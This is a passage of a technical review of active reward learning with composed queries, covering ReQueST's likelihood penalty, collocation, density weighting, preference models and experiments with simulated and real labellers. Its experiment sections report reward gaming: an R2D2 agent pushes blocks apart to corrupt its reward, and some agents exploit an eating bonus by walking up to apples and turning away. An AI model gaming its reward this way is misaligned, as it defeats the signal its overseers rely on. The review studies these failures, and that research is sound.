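This multiplies each trajectory's probability under the generative model by a bonus for being informative. λ sets how much lower probability a gain in J can offset. One extra unit of J makes up for a trajectory being 2.7 times less probable when λ = 1, and 22,000 times less probable when λ = 0.1.

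The highest point of a distribution can look very different from its usual samples. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so in practice nobody will ever see the most probable sequence.

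Suppose a scene has 100 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution, and J depends on only one of them. Maximizing J under a likelihood penalty sets that feature to an unusual value and the other 99 to exactly zero. In a real scene with the same unusual value, the other 99 features would vary as usual. The composed scene is therefore oddly blank apart from the queried feature, even though its probability density is far higher than a real scene's.

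In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for images of unusually high likelihood under diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Depending on the noise level at which the search began, they found blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures. The training data contained no cartoons, and the models' normal sampling never returned such images. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood. On a set of face photographs, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

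ReQueST used a different kind of generative model, and J pulls its queries away from the peak of p. Even so, the result suggests that a higher λ may not always make a query look more natural, and that beyond some point it may only make the query blander. One alternative is to show the person a sample from p(τ) × exp(J(τ) / λ). Such queries would be less informative on average, but their other details would vary as they do in real scenes.

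### When an impossible jump pays off

The right λ also depends on the length of the query, in a different way for each acquisition function. Both log p and J₊ are sums over steps, but J_u is an average, so its range doesn't depend on the query's length.

Suppose λ = 1 and an impossible jump lowers log p by 20 but takes the dot to a spot where the reward model predicts the maximum reward of 1 per step. If the query lasts 10 steps, the dot can gain at most 10, so the optimiser will leave the jump out. If the query lasts 50 steps, the gain is 50 and the optimiser will include it. Under J_u with three categories, the disagreement can't exceed log 3, or about 1.1, however long the query is, so the optimiser will leave the jump out unless λ is below about 0.055. The same λ can therefore penalise the jump too weakly under J₊ and very strongly under J_u.

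Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the best λ may depend on the scale of J, but report that one value generally worked well for all four functions. Their final settings are a weak test of this because they used a positive, finite λ only for queries that were single images of handwritten digits, and even there they chose 0.1 for uncertainty and 0.01 for novelty.

A stricter way to prevent jumps is shooting, a method of searching for trajectories used in robot motion planning. The optimiser chooses only the actions (and perhaps the start), and the dynamics model computes the states that follow, so the trajectory always obeys the model and jumps are impossible. In collocation, another method, the optimiser chooses the states as well as the actions, and a penalty or constraint pushes them to be consistent with each other. ReQueST with a finite λ is a form of collocation in which log p provides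 the penalty.

Collocation makes the search easier than shooting does. In shooting, a small change to the first action alters every later state, so it is hard for the optimiser to identify which action caused a bad result. In collocation, changing one state affects only its fit with the neighbouring states. Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, describe a robot that has to push a thermos with a stick. Early in the search, the plan shows the stick flying through the air by itself. This breaks the laws of motion, but it lets the optimiser discover that moving the stick to the thermos is worthwhile. Later in the search, the optimiser finds a way for the robot to carry it there. A shooting method never discovered that the robot should pick up the stick, because it was unlikely to try the right actions.

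In that work, λ has another job. Rybkin and colleagues want plans that a robot can carry out, so they treat the dynamics as a constraint. Their objective subtracts the following amount from the predicted reward at each step:

λ × (squared gap between the planned state and the predicted state − tolerance)

The algorithm raises λ while the gap is larger than the tolerance, so the penalty on the flying stick grows until the plan no longer contains it. They point out that maximising the likelihood instead would require someone to set the balance by hand. ReQueST takes that approach with a fixed λ, so a violation that raises J enough can survive the search, and the person will see the stick fly.

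Recent work still uses collocation to plan with learned models. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) optimises compressed states and actions together, subject to the learned dynamics. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) also lets the search move the states freely, but for image-based models it follows only the gradients with respect to actions, because gradients through the state inputs are brittle.

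ReQueST's driving queries used shooting, which Reddy and colleagues label "λ = ∞". Shooting excludes every trajectory that departs from the dynamics model's predictions and then maximises J over the rest, so the low-reward car could still drive off the road as fast as possible. The label is easy to misread, because an enormous λ in the formula ought to make J negligible. An enormous λ has the same effect as shooting only if the start is fixed and the dynamics model is equally confident everywhere. Every trajectory that follows the model's predictions then has the same, highest possible log p, so the choice between them depends on J. If gravel is harder to predict than tarmac, the optimiser would choose the most predictable trajectory under an enormous λ, whatever its J.

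Reddy and colleagues first tried the ordinary penalty on the driving game, but it produced incomprehensible clips even with a high λ. They then fixed the first image to a real one. For each later state, their dynamics model predicts a blend of five possible outcomes, and they let the optimiser change only the proportions of the blend. They report that this version was easier to optimise and that its clips were easier to understand, so the original trouble may have come partly from the search getting stuck.

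Rahtz and colleagues also used shooting, and simplified the method further, leaving out the uncertainty function, the novelty function and the likelihood term. Their first 500 clips came from random actions. For the next 200, the optimiser adjusted the actions to maximise the predicted reward in half of the clips and minimise it in the other half.

The drawback of a hard constraint is that it limits where a query can go in the time available. Even at top speed, the dot on the map needs more than 70 steps to get from (0, 0) to the upper right quarter. A feasible one-step query can't show the trap. A query of a few hundred steps could, but the person would have to watch a long walk before reaching the informative part.

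### Choosing λ in a one-dimensional example

Whatever form the restraint takes, someone has to decide how strong it should be. A small example shows what the decision depends on. Let each possible query be a single number x that measures how unusual a scene is, with 0 the most ordinary. The data follow a standard normal distribution, so 16% of real scenes lie above x = 1, about 2% above x = 2 and only 3 in 100,000 above x = 4. Stranger scenes are more informative, with J(x) = x. Apart from a constant, log p(x) is −x²/2, so the optimiser maximises:

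x − λx²/2

The slope of this curve is 1 − λx, which is zero at x = 1/λ. The optimiser therefore picks x = 1 when λ = 1, x = 2 when λ = ½ and x = 4 when λ = ¼.

If J were the only criterion, the smallest λ would always be best. But the example has so far left out that people make more mistakes about stranger scenes. Suppose the person's error rate ε on a yes-or-no question is 5% at x = 1, 25% at x = 2, and 50% at x = 4, which is no better than tossing a coin.

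If both answers are equally likely in advance, an answer with error rate ε carries 1 − H(ε) bits of information, where H is the entropy formula from the previous section. Multiplying J by this factor gives a discounted value for each query:

| λ | Query x | Label error ε | 1 − H(ε) | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ½ | 2 | 25% | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ¼ | 4 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

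Of these three settings, λ = 1 is the best. Going from x = 1 to x = 2 doubles J but reduces the information in the answer by almost three quarters. A much larger λ would also be worse. With λ = 2, the query is x = ½, which is worth at most 0.5 even if the person never makes a mistake. The best λ is therefore near 1, although the exact optimum depends on how quickly the errors grow between x = 1 and x = 2.

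Now suppose the finished agent will work at x = 4. The value of an answer then depends on how much it reveals about what the person wants at x = 4, instead of simply growing with x. Let this relevance be 1 for a question asked at x = 4 and shrink with each unit of distance from that point.

If the relevance halves with each unit of distance, a question at x = 1 is worth ⅛ × 0.71 = 0.09 and one at x = 2 is worth ¼ × 0.19 = 0.05, so λ = 1 is still better. If the relevance falls to a tenth with each unit, the values are 0.0007 and 0.0019, so λ = ½ is better. In general, λ = ½ is better when the relevance falls by a factor of more than about 3.8 per unit. A question at x = 4 is worth nothing in either case, because the answer is a coin toss.

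Lowering λ is therefore only a partial remedy when the agent will work in unfamiliar conditions, and making the strange scenes easier to judge would help more. If a clearer clip or an expert brought the error rate at x = 4 down to 25%, a question there would be worth 0.19. That is more than any other option, and no setting of λ can achieve it.

Reddy and colleagues use the penalty to keep queries comprehensible to the person and similar to what the agent will meet in use. When the agent works in the same conditions as before, familiar scenes serve both aims. At x = 4 the aims conflict, and a single λ cannot represent both. As expected, the best λ in their experiments varied from task to task.

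### Density weighting, the older version

Penalizing informative but unusual questions is an older idea than composing queries. McCallum and Nigam, in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, trained a committee of classifiers to sort documents by topic. They chose which documents to label by combining the committee's disagreement about each document with an estimate of how densely other documents clustered around it. Their method needed less than two thirds as many labelled examples as earlier committee methods.

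A decade later, Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, put the idea into a general formula. They were teaching programs to pick out items such as names in text, and they worried about outliers. A sentence may be hard to label because it is a garbled fragment unlike any other. Its label would settle that one case but say little about the rest. Their score, information density, is:

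Score(x) = informativeness of x × (average similarity of x to all the unlabelled examples)^β

The exponent β sets the weight given to typicality. The logarithm of the product is log informativeness + β × log similarity, which has the same form as ReQueST's objective, with β in place of λ.

Multiplying instead of adding would avoid part of the trouble with scale. In the one-dimensional example, the product x × p(x)^β is highest at x = 1/√β, and doubling J to 2x, perhaps through a change of units, doesn't move that maximum. Under ReQueST's sum, the same doubling moves the query from 1/λ to 2/λ. A product also gives any uninformative question a score of zero, however probable it is, whereas a sum can rank a useless but probable trajectory above an informative one. However, multiplying would not work directly for J₊ or J₋, because predicted rewards can be negative.

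Settles and Craven compared 15 selection strategies on eight collections of text, with up to 150 queries each. They measured the area under the learning curve, which has a maximum of 150. Information density had the best average, at 92.2, against 91.4 for its underlying entropy score alone and 83.1 for random selection. It beat entropy alone on six of the eight collections. Weighting by density therefore helped, but much less than choosing by uncertainty did. They set β to 1 "arbitrarily", so a tuned value might have done better.

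The same experiments show how much the choice between sums and averages can matter. When Settles and Craven added up the uncertainty over all the words in a sentence, the average area was 90.7. When they divided the total by the sentence's length, the average area fell to 78.0, which is worse than choosing at random. Averaging sometimes favoured short sentences with little or nothing to label. ReQueST fixes the length of its queries in advance, so it avoids this bias.

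Density weighting was also used on an easier problem. Settles and Craven selected queries from a pool of sentences that people had written, so at worst they wasted a label on an odd sentence. An optimiser that composes its own queries can produce ones that could never exist. The likelihood term then has to exclude impossible queries as well as unrepresentative ones, and a setting that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

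### Putting the doubt into the answer instead

The worked example suggests instead estimating how reliable each answer will be, then choosing queries by the information gain calculated from those estimates. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this reliability poorly because it ignores how strange the two clips are.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, replace it with a model in which people struggle to compare items that are nearly identical and also items that have almost nothing in common. Each item is a point in space, and the person prefers whichever item is closer to a hidden ideal point. The person misjudges each squared distance by a random amount that grows in proportion to the squared distance itself. With D₁ and D₂ as the squared distances from the ideal to the two items, and σ₀ as the general level of noise, the probability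 of preferring the first item is:

P = Φ((D₂ − D₁) / (σ₀ × √(D₁² + D₂²)))

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve, such as the one in the Bradley–Terry formula, that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the ideal is at 1 and σ₀ is 0.5. The person picks the item closer to the ideal 63% of the time when the items are at 0.1 and −0.1, 88% of the time when they are at 1 and −1, and only 63% of the time when they are at 10 and −10. The usual model would predict near-certainty in the last case.

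Nadagouda and colleagues then compose the pair that maximises information gain under this model. They centre the pair on the current best guess of the person's ideal and place the two items along the direction of greatest uncertainty. The items end up moderately far apart without a separate penalty, because the formula already treats answers about distant items as unreliable. They apply the method to choosing text summaries and to tuning the controls of a simulated robot, where the person compares the resulting motion.

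This removes the need to choose λ, but σ₀ takes over part of its role, and someone still has to set it or estimate it from real answers. The model also makes unreliability depend on an item's distance from what the person wants. A video in which a car passes through a wall might be confusing for a different reason, and the formula would not mark it as a bad question.

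## What experiments with composed queries found

In the first experiments with composed queries, a program answered according to the true reward, so the results indicate how useful such queries are when the answers can be trusted. Later work had real people answer and tried other ways of composing queries.

### Three tasks with a simulated person

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, on the map and in Car Racing, a video game seen from above. For the digits and the map, they made the test conditions differ from the training conditions:

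| Task | Training | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Images of 5 to 9 | Images of 0 to 4 | Share of digits classified correctly |
| Map | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (1, 1) | Share of runs that reach the goal and avoid the trap |
| Car Racing | Ordinary game | Same | True reward, with a bonus for new road and a penalty for leaving the road |

The experiments compared ReQueST with two baselines whose queries were limited to real behaviour in the training environment. The first showed the behaviour of an agent following the current reward model, much as in Christiano and colleagues' loop, and the second showed random actions. The digit task involves no behaviour, so the baseline there drew training images. Each method ran with three random seeds, which is few for reinforcement learning.

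ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines. On the map, the baselines' agents never reached the goal from (1, 1), and 75% of their runs ended in the trap. Their reward models recognised no unsafe states. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and its agents never entered the trap.

The design made a large difference almost inevitable, however. A classifier trained only on the labels 5 to 9 cannot learn to answer "3", and real paths from the lower left rarely come near the trap. Reddy and colleagues call the map result "unsurprising". Under the training conditions, the baselines did at least as well as ReQueST on both the digits and the map. If the agent will work where it trained, labels on real examples seem at least as good as labels on composed ones.

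Car Racing is more informative because ReQueST still beat the baselines even though the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the baselines' queries, which were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. But the baselines also lacked ReQueST's four acquisition functions. A driver in the real game who deliberately sought out low predicted reward would have left the road too, so the result doesn't show that the clips had to be imaginary, though imagining them avoids the need to crash.

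### Where the advantage came from

Another comparison, with a baseline that also used the generative model but drew queries at random instead of optimising them, helps to separate the two explanations. The optimised queries were clearly better in Car Racing, but on the digits and the map they only made learning faster. Random queries on the map were positions spread evenly over the whole square, so some would have landed in the trap by chance. For the digits and the map, most of the benefit probably came from being able to ask about unvisited places, while in Car Racing it mattered a good deal which clips the person saw.

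Reddy and colleagues also removed the acquisition functions one at a time:

- **Digits.** This task used only uncertainty (J_u) and novelty (J_n). Removing J_u hurt. Removing J_n hurt at first but helped later on, because the novelty queries became repetitive. They were far from the labelled images according to the distance formula, but to the eye they were grainy versions of the same few digits.
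- **Map.** Only the removal of J_u hurt. The remaining functions could evidently make up for the loss of any one of the others.
- **Car Racing.** Removing J₋, which seeks low predicted reward, did the most damage. Without it, the training data contained few examples of the car off the road.

J₋ succeeded even though it is not meant to estimate the value of information. This suggests that a good score for a single query can fail to reflect properties of the whole dataset, such as whether it contains enough examples of a rare category.

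### What the λ sweep supports

An intermediate penalty weight worked best for the digits, zero worked best on the map, and the hard constraint (λ = ∞) worked best in Car Racing. Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to distribution shift. They argue that it makes sense to give up some realism for information when the test conditions differ greatly from the training conditions. In Car Racing the conditions were similar, and strange clips can be hard for a person to label, so it made sense to stay close to the data.

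This explanation is plausible, but each of the three results has a problem.

In the digit experiment, Reddy and colleagues trained the generative model on all ten digits for simplicity, so an image of a 3 was not improbable under p(τ) even though the training environment contained no 3s. The penalty kept the images looking like digits, but it did not keep them close to the training environment's distribution. The classifier also read each image in the compressed form produced by the same model, so its inputs were already suited to the test digits. If the generative model had been trained only on 5 to 9, it might have drawn 3s badly, and the penalty would probably have discouraged queries containing them. The best λ could then have been quite different.

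On the map, Reddy and colleagues tried only λ = 0 and λ = ∞. Under the hard constraint (λ = ∞), a query of one move cannot show the trap. They describe the comparison as a sanity check whose outcome they expected. They wrote the dynamics by hand (the new position is the old position plus the velocity, with some noise), and at λ = 0 the optimiser ignores the dynamics. The experiment shows that a label inside the trap is valuable, but it does not test whether a learned model could have produced the query.

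In Car Racing, the only one of the three tasks with learned dynamics, a program supplied the labels, so human confusion cannot explain why the hard constraint did better. The hard constraint was also used with a different search method, which may have worked better. Or labels on unrealistic images may have trained the reward model on scenes the agent would never encounter.

The tasks also differed in query length, type of generative model and acquisition functions. An experiment to test whether distribution shift determines the best λ would have to keep the task fixed and vary only the shift.

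### Real people and a cliff edge

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with human contractors in a first-person, three-dimensional world. Two apples lay in the open, and a third lay behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off. In the other, the arena contained two red blocks, and the distance between them set the reward an ordinary agent received. Moving a block could corrupt that reward, so any contact with them counted as unsafe. Each version came in three sizes, and the smaller arenas were harder because the hazards were closer to the apples.

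Most of the human effort went into the simulator, whose recordings took 160 person-hours. The reward sketches took 10 person-hours, eight for the 500 random clips and two for the 200 optimised ones. Labelling, which active learning tries to reduce, accounted for only about 6% of the human time. Unless the recordings also serve other tasks, the method saves labels but requires a great deal of exploration.

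For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained R2D2, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the true reward. The results at the cliff edge were:

| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | About 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than R2D2 |
| R2D2 | 3 | More than 900 falls in training, even in the best case |
| Random actions | About 1 | Fell in about half of the test episodes |

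All of ReQueST's falls during training were mistakes by the contractors who made the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent such mistakes and believe that more careful contractors could bring the number of falls close to zero.

In the world with the blocks, R2D2 hardly ate any apples. It learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. Only ReQueST could do the task. This comparison favours ReQueST by design, because its agent took its reward from a model of the contractors' sketches, and moving the blocks could not corrupt that reward. The agent still bumped into the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they stood close to the apples.

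In one variant of the experiment, Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording that contained an unsafe event, retrained the dynamics model and collected new sketches. The agents were about as safe as before. This is probably the best evidence for ReQueST's main claim, that an agent can learn to avoid an accident that nobody has recorded. It worked because the sketches turn negative before the agent reaches the edge, so the clips did not have to show the fall.

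The second variant replaced the sketches with the three labels of the original ReQueST. This agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no good examples to learn from. Sketches avoid this problem because they also give credit for approaching an apple.

But sketches rewarded agents for being near an apple, which gave them no reason to eat it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a handwritten bonus for eating, which applied whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and soon afterwards dropped to 0.1 or less. Some agents learned to collect the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

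The trial doesn't show that optimised queries are better than random ones, because there was no comparison with a reward model trained only on random clips. The agents' performance also levelled off at about 250 sketches, so better-chosen clips may not have improved it much.

The safety argument also has a gap. The reward model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the model's settings by running agents in the actual world. They acknowledge that this would not be possible for a real task, where each run could cause an accident. Computing time would be another obstacle, since planning an episode of about 15 seconds took 15 minutes on 50 machines.

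Rahtz and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method:

- **People can explore safely and in sufficient quantity.** This may fail for helicopter flight, which few people can do. Aerobatics would be harder still, because the recordings would have to include the manoeuvres themselves.
- **Danger gives some warning.** Between holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor and dropping it, there is hardly any intermediate state that a person could mark as risky. Training on plastic cups might help if the dynamics model generalises.
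- **People can recognise unsafe states.** Rahtz and colleagues think this is reasonable for current tasks, but they warn that future AI systems may find forms of tampering that people cannot detect.

### Comparisons composed in a learned model

ReQueST asks for a judgement of every step. Later methods reduce the person's work by asking which of two imagined trajectories is better. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, MoP-RL, which takes the trajectories from the agent's own planning. The planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, keeps the ones with the highest predicted reward, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The plans go from mostly poor in the early rounds to mostly good in the late ones. MoP-RL saves some trajectories from every round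 and shows the person the pairs with the highest information gain. Because the planner has already generated these trajectories, composing queries needs hardly any extra computation.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a method that learns from preferences without a dynamics model. In a simple maze with 60 questions, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration. For one user, MoP-RL therefore needed 1,030 runs in total and PEBBLE needed 350. If every user can share the preliminary runs, both methods need 1,150 runs in total for five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer than PEBBLE for more than five.

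In a version of the maze where the agent saw only images, MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time after 2,800 runs in total, or 69% when it also had ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 8,300. The simulated person in these experiments made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were nearly equal. Liu and colleagues did not test MoP-RL with questions about real trajectories, so its advantage may come from planning with a learned model and have little to do with the questions.

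Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a more direct comparison. They consider agents that can't try anything out, as in intensive care, and have to learn from existing records. Their method, Sim-OPRL, treats the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways. It seeks out behaviour whose reward is uncertain but avoids behaviour whose consequences are uncertain. For each reward model R_i in an ensemble, it finds the policy that maximises:

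R_i − λ_T × disagreement between the dynamics models

It then runs these policies inside the learned dynamics and shows the person the two trajectories whose comparison divides the reward models most.

The second term serves a similar purpose to ReQueST's likelihood penalty, but it doesn't necessarily rule out the gravel from the previous section. If several dynamics models were trained on plenty of gravel and give the same estimate of how unpredictable it is, their disagreement is zero, so there is no penalty.

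Pace and colleagues counted how many questions each method needed to bring an agent within 20 points of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Environment | Recorded trajectories, chosen by disagreement | Composed trajectories (Sim-OPRL) | Trajectories run in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
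| Simulated running | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Composed questions beat recorded ones in every experiment, though by very different amounts. Access to the real environment was usually better still, since it also improves the dynamics model. In the small artificial problem, performance dropped when Pace and colleagues removed the penalty on uncertain consequences from either the composed questions or the final policy. This supports penalizing uncertainty in some form, but the evidence comes from a single, very simple problem.

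Their theory also explains how a poor dynamics model makes questions less useful. Let ε be the shortfall in return that the designer will accept, and ε_T the shortfall that the dynamics model would cause even if the reward were known exactly. The number of questions needed then grows in proportion to:

1 / (ε − ε_T)²

If the designer accepts a shortfall of 20, a dynamics model with ε_T = 15 requires four times as many questions as one with ε_T = 10. At ε_T = 20, no number of questions is enough. Rahtz and colleagues spent 16 times as long on exploration as on sketches, which may therefore have been a sensible way to divide the work.

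### Composing the scene as well

CRED, which changes the environment as well as the trajectories, has appeared in two versions. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) tested it on choosing routes for ten simulated users with different preferences. In one task, a robot crossed a grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. It learned on one layout, then had to find good routes on three others. In the other task, CRED learned on an artificial network of nine junctions and was then applied to a real street map.

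On the new grids, CRED's routes earned on average 0.7% less than the best possible reward. The best alternative, which picked the most informative pair from a set of random trajectories, earned 4.4% less. On the street map, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33%. CRED needed about 15 questions to get there, compared with about 25 for random trajectories.

The improvement came from combining CRED's trajectories based on sampled reward functions with its search over environments. On the grids, neither part alone did better than random trajectories, and on the street map each did worse (shortfalls of 1.7% and 3.5%). According to Tung and colleagues, random trajectories did well because they don't have to reach the goal and so vary more.

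The 2026 version, *CRED*, adds a lunar lander in changing wind and a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. The learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the robot arm and 0.906 for a delivery route. Choosing environments at random instead of searching for informative ones gave worse results, except on the delivery route, where CRED did not beat random trajectories in random environments.

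The order changed when people answered. Twenty-five participants compared pairs of routes, drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene, and answered six questions per task. The medians were:

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories in random environments | Trajectories from the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
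| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead over random trajectories in accuracy on the table task. Random trajectories had been competitive on the delivery route with simulated users, but they fell well behind with real users, who also found them harder to compare. This is probably because people find it awkward to judge a route that wanders without reaching its destination, even though such a route is informative to a program. The smaller number of questions may also have contributed. Either way, the findings of all the experiments that relied on simulated answers may not hold for real people.

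The researchers told the participants what to prefer, for example that the arm should not pass over electronics, so that there would be a correct reward to compare with. The study therefore did not measure the participants' own preferences.

CRED keeps its scenes plausible without a likelihood penalty by having the designer decide which features of the environment may change and by how much. For example, the wind strength may vary between 1 and 20, or the surface of a road may change. This works because the reward in these tasks is a weighted sum of a few known features. A designer could not list such features for an environment of raw images like that of Rahtz and colleagues.

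### Queries that someone has to try out

Some preferences depend on how a thing feels, so people have to try it before they can judge it. Park and Collins (2026) consider assistive devices such as exoskeletons, which are motorised frames that help the wearer move, in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. The wearer tries a new setting and says whether it is better than the previous one. The reward depends on outcomes such as physical effort, which differ from person to person. A question that would be very informative in theory may require a combination of outcomes that no setting can produce for this wearer.

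Their method, SFIHILO, learns two models at once. A forward model predicts the outcomes of each setting, and a reward model predicts how the wearer will judge those outcomes. To score a candidate setting, the algorithm:

1. uses the forward model to predict the outcomes the setting might produce, and the reward model to predict the wearer's answer;
2. updates both models as if each prediction had come true;
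3. measures how much uncertainty would remain about a group of other settings, chosen because the wearer's preference between them and the current setting is still unclear.

It then picks the setting that should reduce this uncertainty the most. Ordinary information gain measures only what the answer to the question itself would reveal. SFIHILO also counts a trial's improvement to the forward model, provided that this will help with later questions.

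Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated wearers with eight outcomes each. They counted the questions needed before the reward model predicted preferences with no more than 10% error:

| Way of choosing | Questions |
|---|---|
| Random | 958 |
| Information gain | 563 |
| SFIHILO | 413 |

At two minutes per trial, SFIHILO would save about 18 hours compared with random choice, but the wearer would still need almost 14 hours of trials. Much of that time goes to comparing settings that are nearly equally good. For pairs with at least a moderate difference in reward, about 50 questions were enough.

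With more outcomes, information gain lost its advantage, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it favored queries in regions with little data, where the plausible reward functions disagree only because each extrapolates differently. It also produced less accurate forward models than random choice, while SFIHILO's were about as accurate as random choice's. This failure is the main worry about informative queries, and it occurred here without unrealistic clips or confused people.

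Better predictions of preferences did not always lead to a better choice of setting. When Park and Collins used the finished models to choose the best setting overall, SFIHILO and information gain did about equally well. SFIHILO did better when they restricted the available settings in 210 different ways, as a new device or a safety rule might. They have not yet tried the method on real wearers.

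### Video models and automatic judges

Poor image quality limited what Rahtz and colleagues could show their contractors, but video generation has improved much since then. Robotics researchers now use video world models, which predict video of what will follow from a robot's actions. These models could in principle produce much clearer queries for people, but several recent systems use another model to judge the imagined behaviour instead.

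*World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to score the generated frames 0 or 1, with instructions that mention the video may contain artefacts. *WMPO* (2025) uses a classifier trained on real recordings to check the imagined video one short stretch at a time. If any stretch looks like a success, the whole attempt counts as one, so a single glitch could earn a reward. In *PRIMT* (2025), language models also compose some of the trajectories. They write programs that generate plausible behaviour for the early comparisons, and later produce altered versions of a winning trajectory to help the reward model identify which steps mattered.

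An automatic judge can label far more clips than a person can, but it is another learned model that may fail on unfamiliar input. *GroundedDream* (2026) notes that a failure classified as a success can inflate the success rate in imagination. For each of its real-robot tasks, it trains a classifier on 50 recordings, sets the threshold with 15 more and tests it on another 15. Even a perfect score on 15 recordings would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18%. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains no reward model for one of the world models it uses, because that world model is not accurate enough to optimise a policy inside it.

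*DreamTrue* (2026) does have people label generated videos, but to evaluate a world model rather than to learn a reward. The researchers generated videos from 240 action sequences for a two-armed robot and asked people whether the robot had succeeded in each. They then compared the answers with the results of running the same actions in a conventional simulator. Videos from earlier models often showed the robot completing a task after a grasp that should have failed. Based on the trend line for those models, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, compared with about 9% for DreamTrue's own model. The success rates in the DreamTrue model's videos were still off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for the earlier models. These errors can occur even if people label every video correctly, because the video itself shows the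 wrong outcome.

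## When the person cannot judge what is shown

Information gain depends on how reliable the person's answer will be. Most methods estimate this only from the difference in reward between the two options, using the Bradley–Terry formula. But people also answer arbitrarily when they cannot make out what they are shown, and an optimiser that composes its own queries can easily produce unrecognisable pictures.

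### Halfway between a 5 and a 7

Kevin Lang and Eric Baum ran into this problem in 1992, when they tried to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits with an algorithm that makes up its own questions. The algorithm had worked in their earlier paper, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, where a program supplied the answers and the task was to learn functions defined by randomly generated networks. Ordinary training did badly on the larger of these networks, fitting only 90% of the training data after 150 hours of computing.

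The algorithm finds the boundary between two categories by bisection. It takes one example of each, has the person label the point halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten labels locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance.

The attempt failed with digits and human labellers. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent. They add that studies in cognitive psychology find this normal, since people rarely place the exact boundary of a concept in the same spot each time.

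Suppose every blend containing between 30% and 70% of the 7 looks like neither digit, so the person guesses. The answer to the first question, at 50%, is already a guess. After ten questions the algorithm reports a boundary that is precise to 0.1 percentage points but could lie almost anywhere between 30% and 70%. A second session with the same person would probably give a different boundary.

Angluin and colleagues responded with a theory of learning in which the person may say "I don't know". In one version, the finished classifier may give any label to images the person couldn't judge, on the grounds that those labels hardly matter. That reasoning is harder to accept for a reward model, because an agent searches for whatever the model overrates and may end up in the states that nobody could judge.

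They also separate errors that vary from errors that persist. If a person gets a question wrong 25% of the time at random, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 10% of the time. If the picture itself is misleading, the person may give the same wrong answer five times, and repeating the question does not help. Angluin and colleagues show that, when a learner can also have its proposed rule checked, anything it can learn efficiently despite persistent wrong answers it can also learn efficiently despite persistent "don't knows". They left open whether the converse holds. Their result is a reason to let people decline to answer.

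### Clips that stayed unreadable

A generative model can remove the blur. When Reddy and colleagues generated digits to maximise the reward models' disagreement, the results looked "ambiguous but coherent", but a well-drawn digit can still be halfway between a 4 and a 9. Their labels came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with labelled ones and always returns an answer, so the experiment could not show whether people would have been as inconsistent as they were in 1992.

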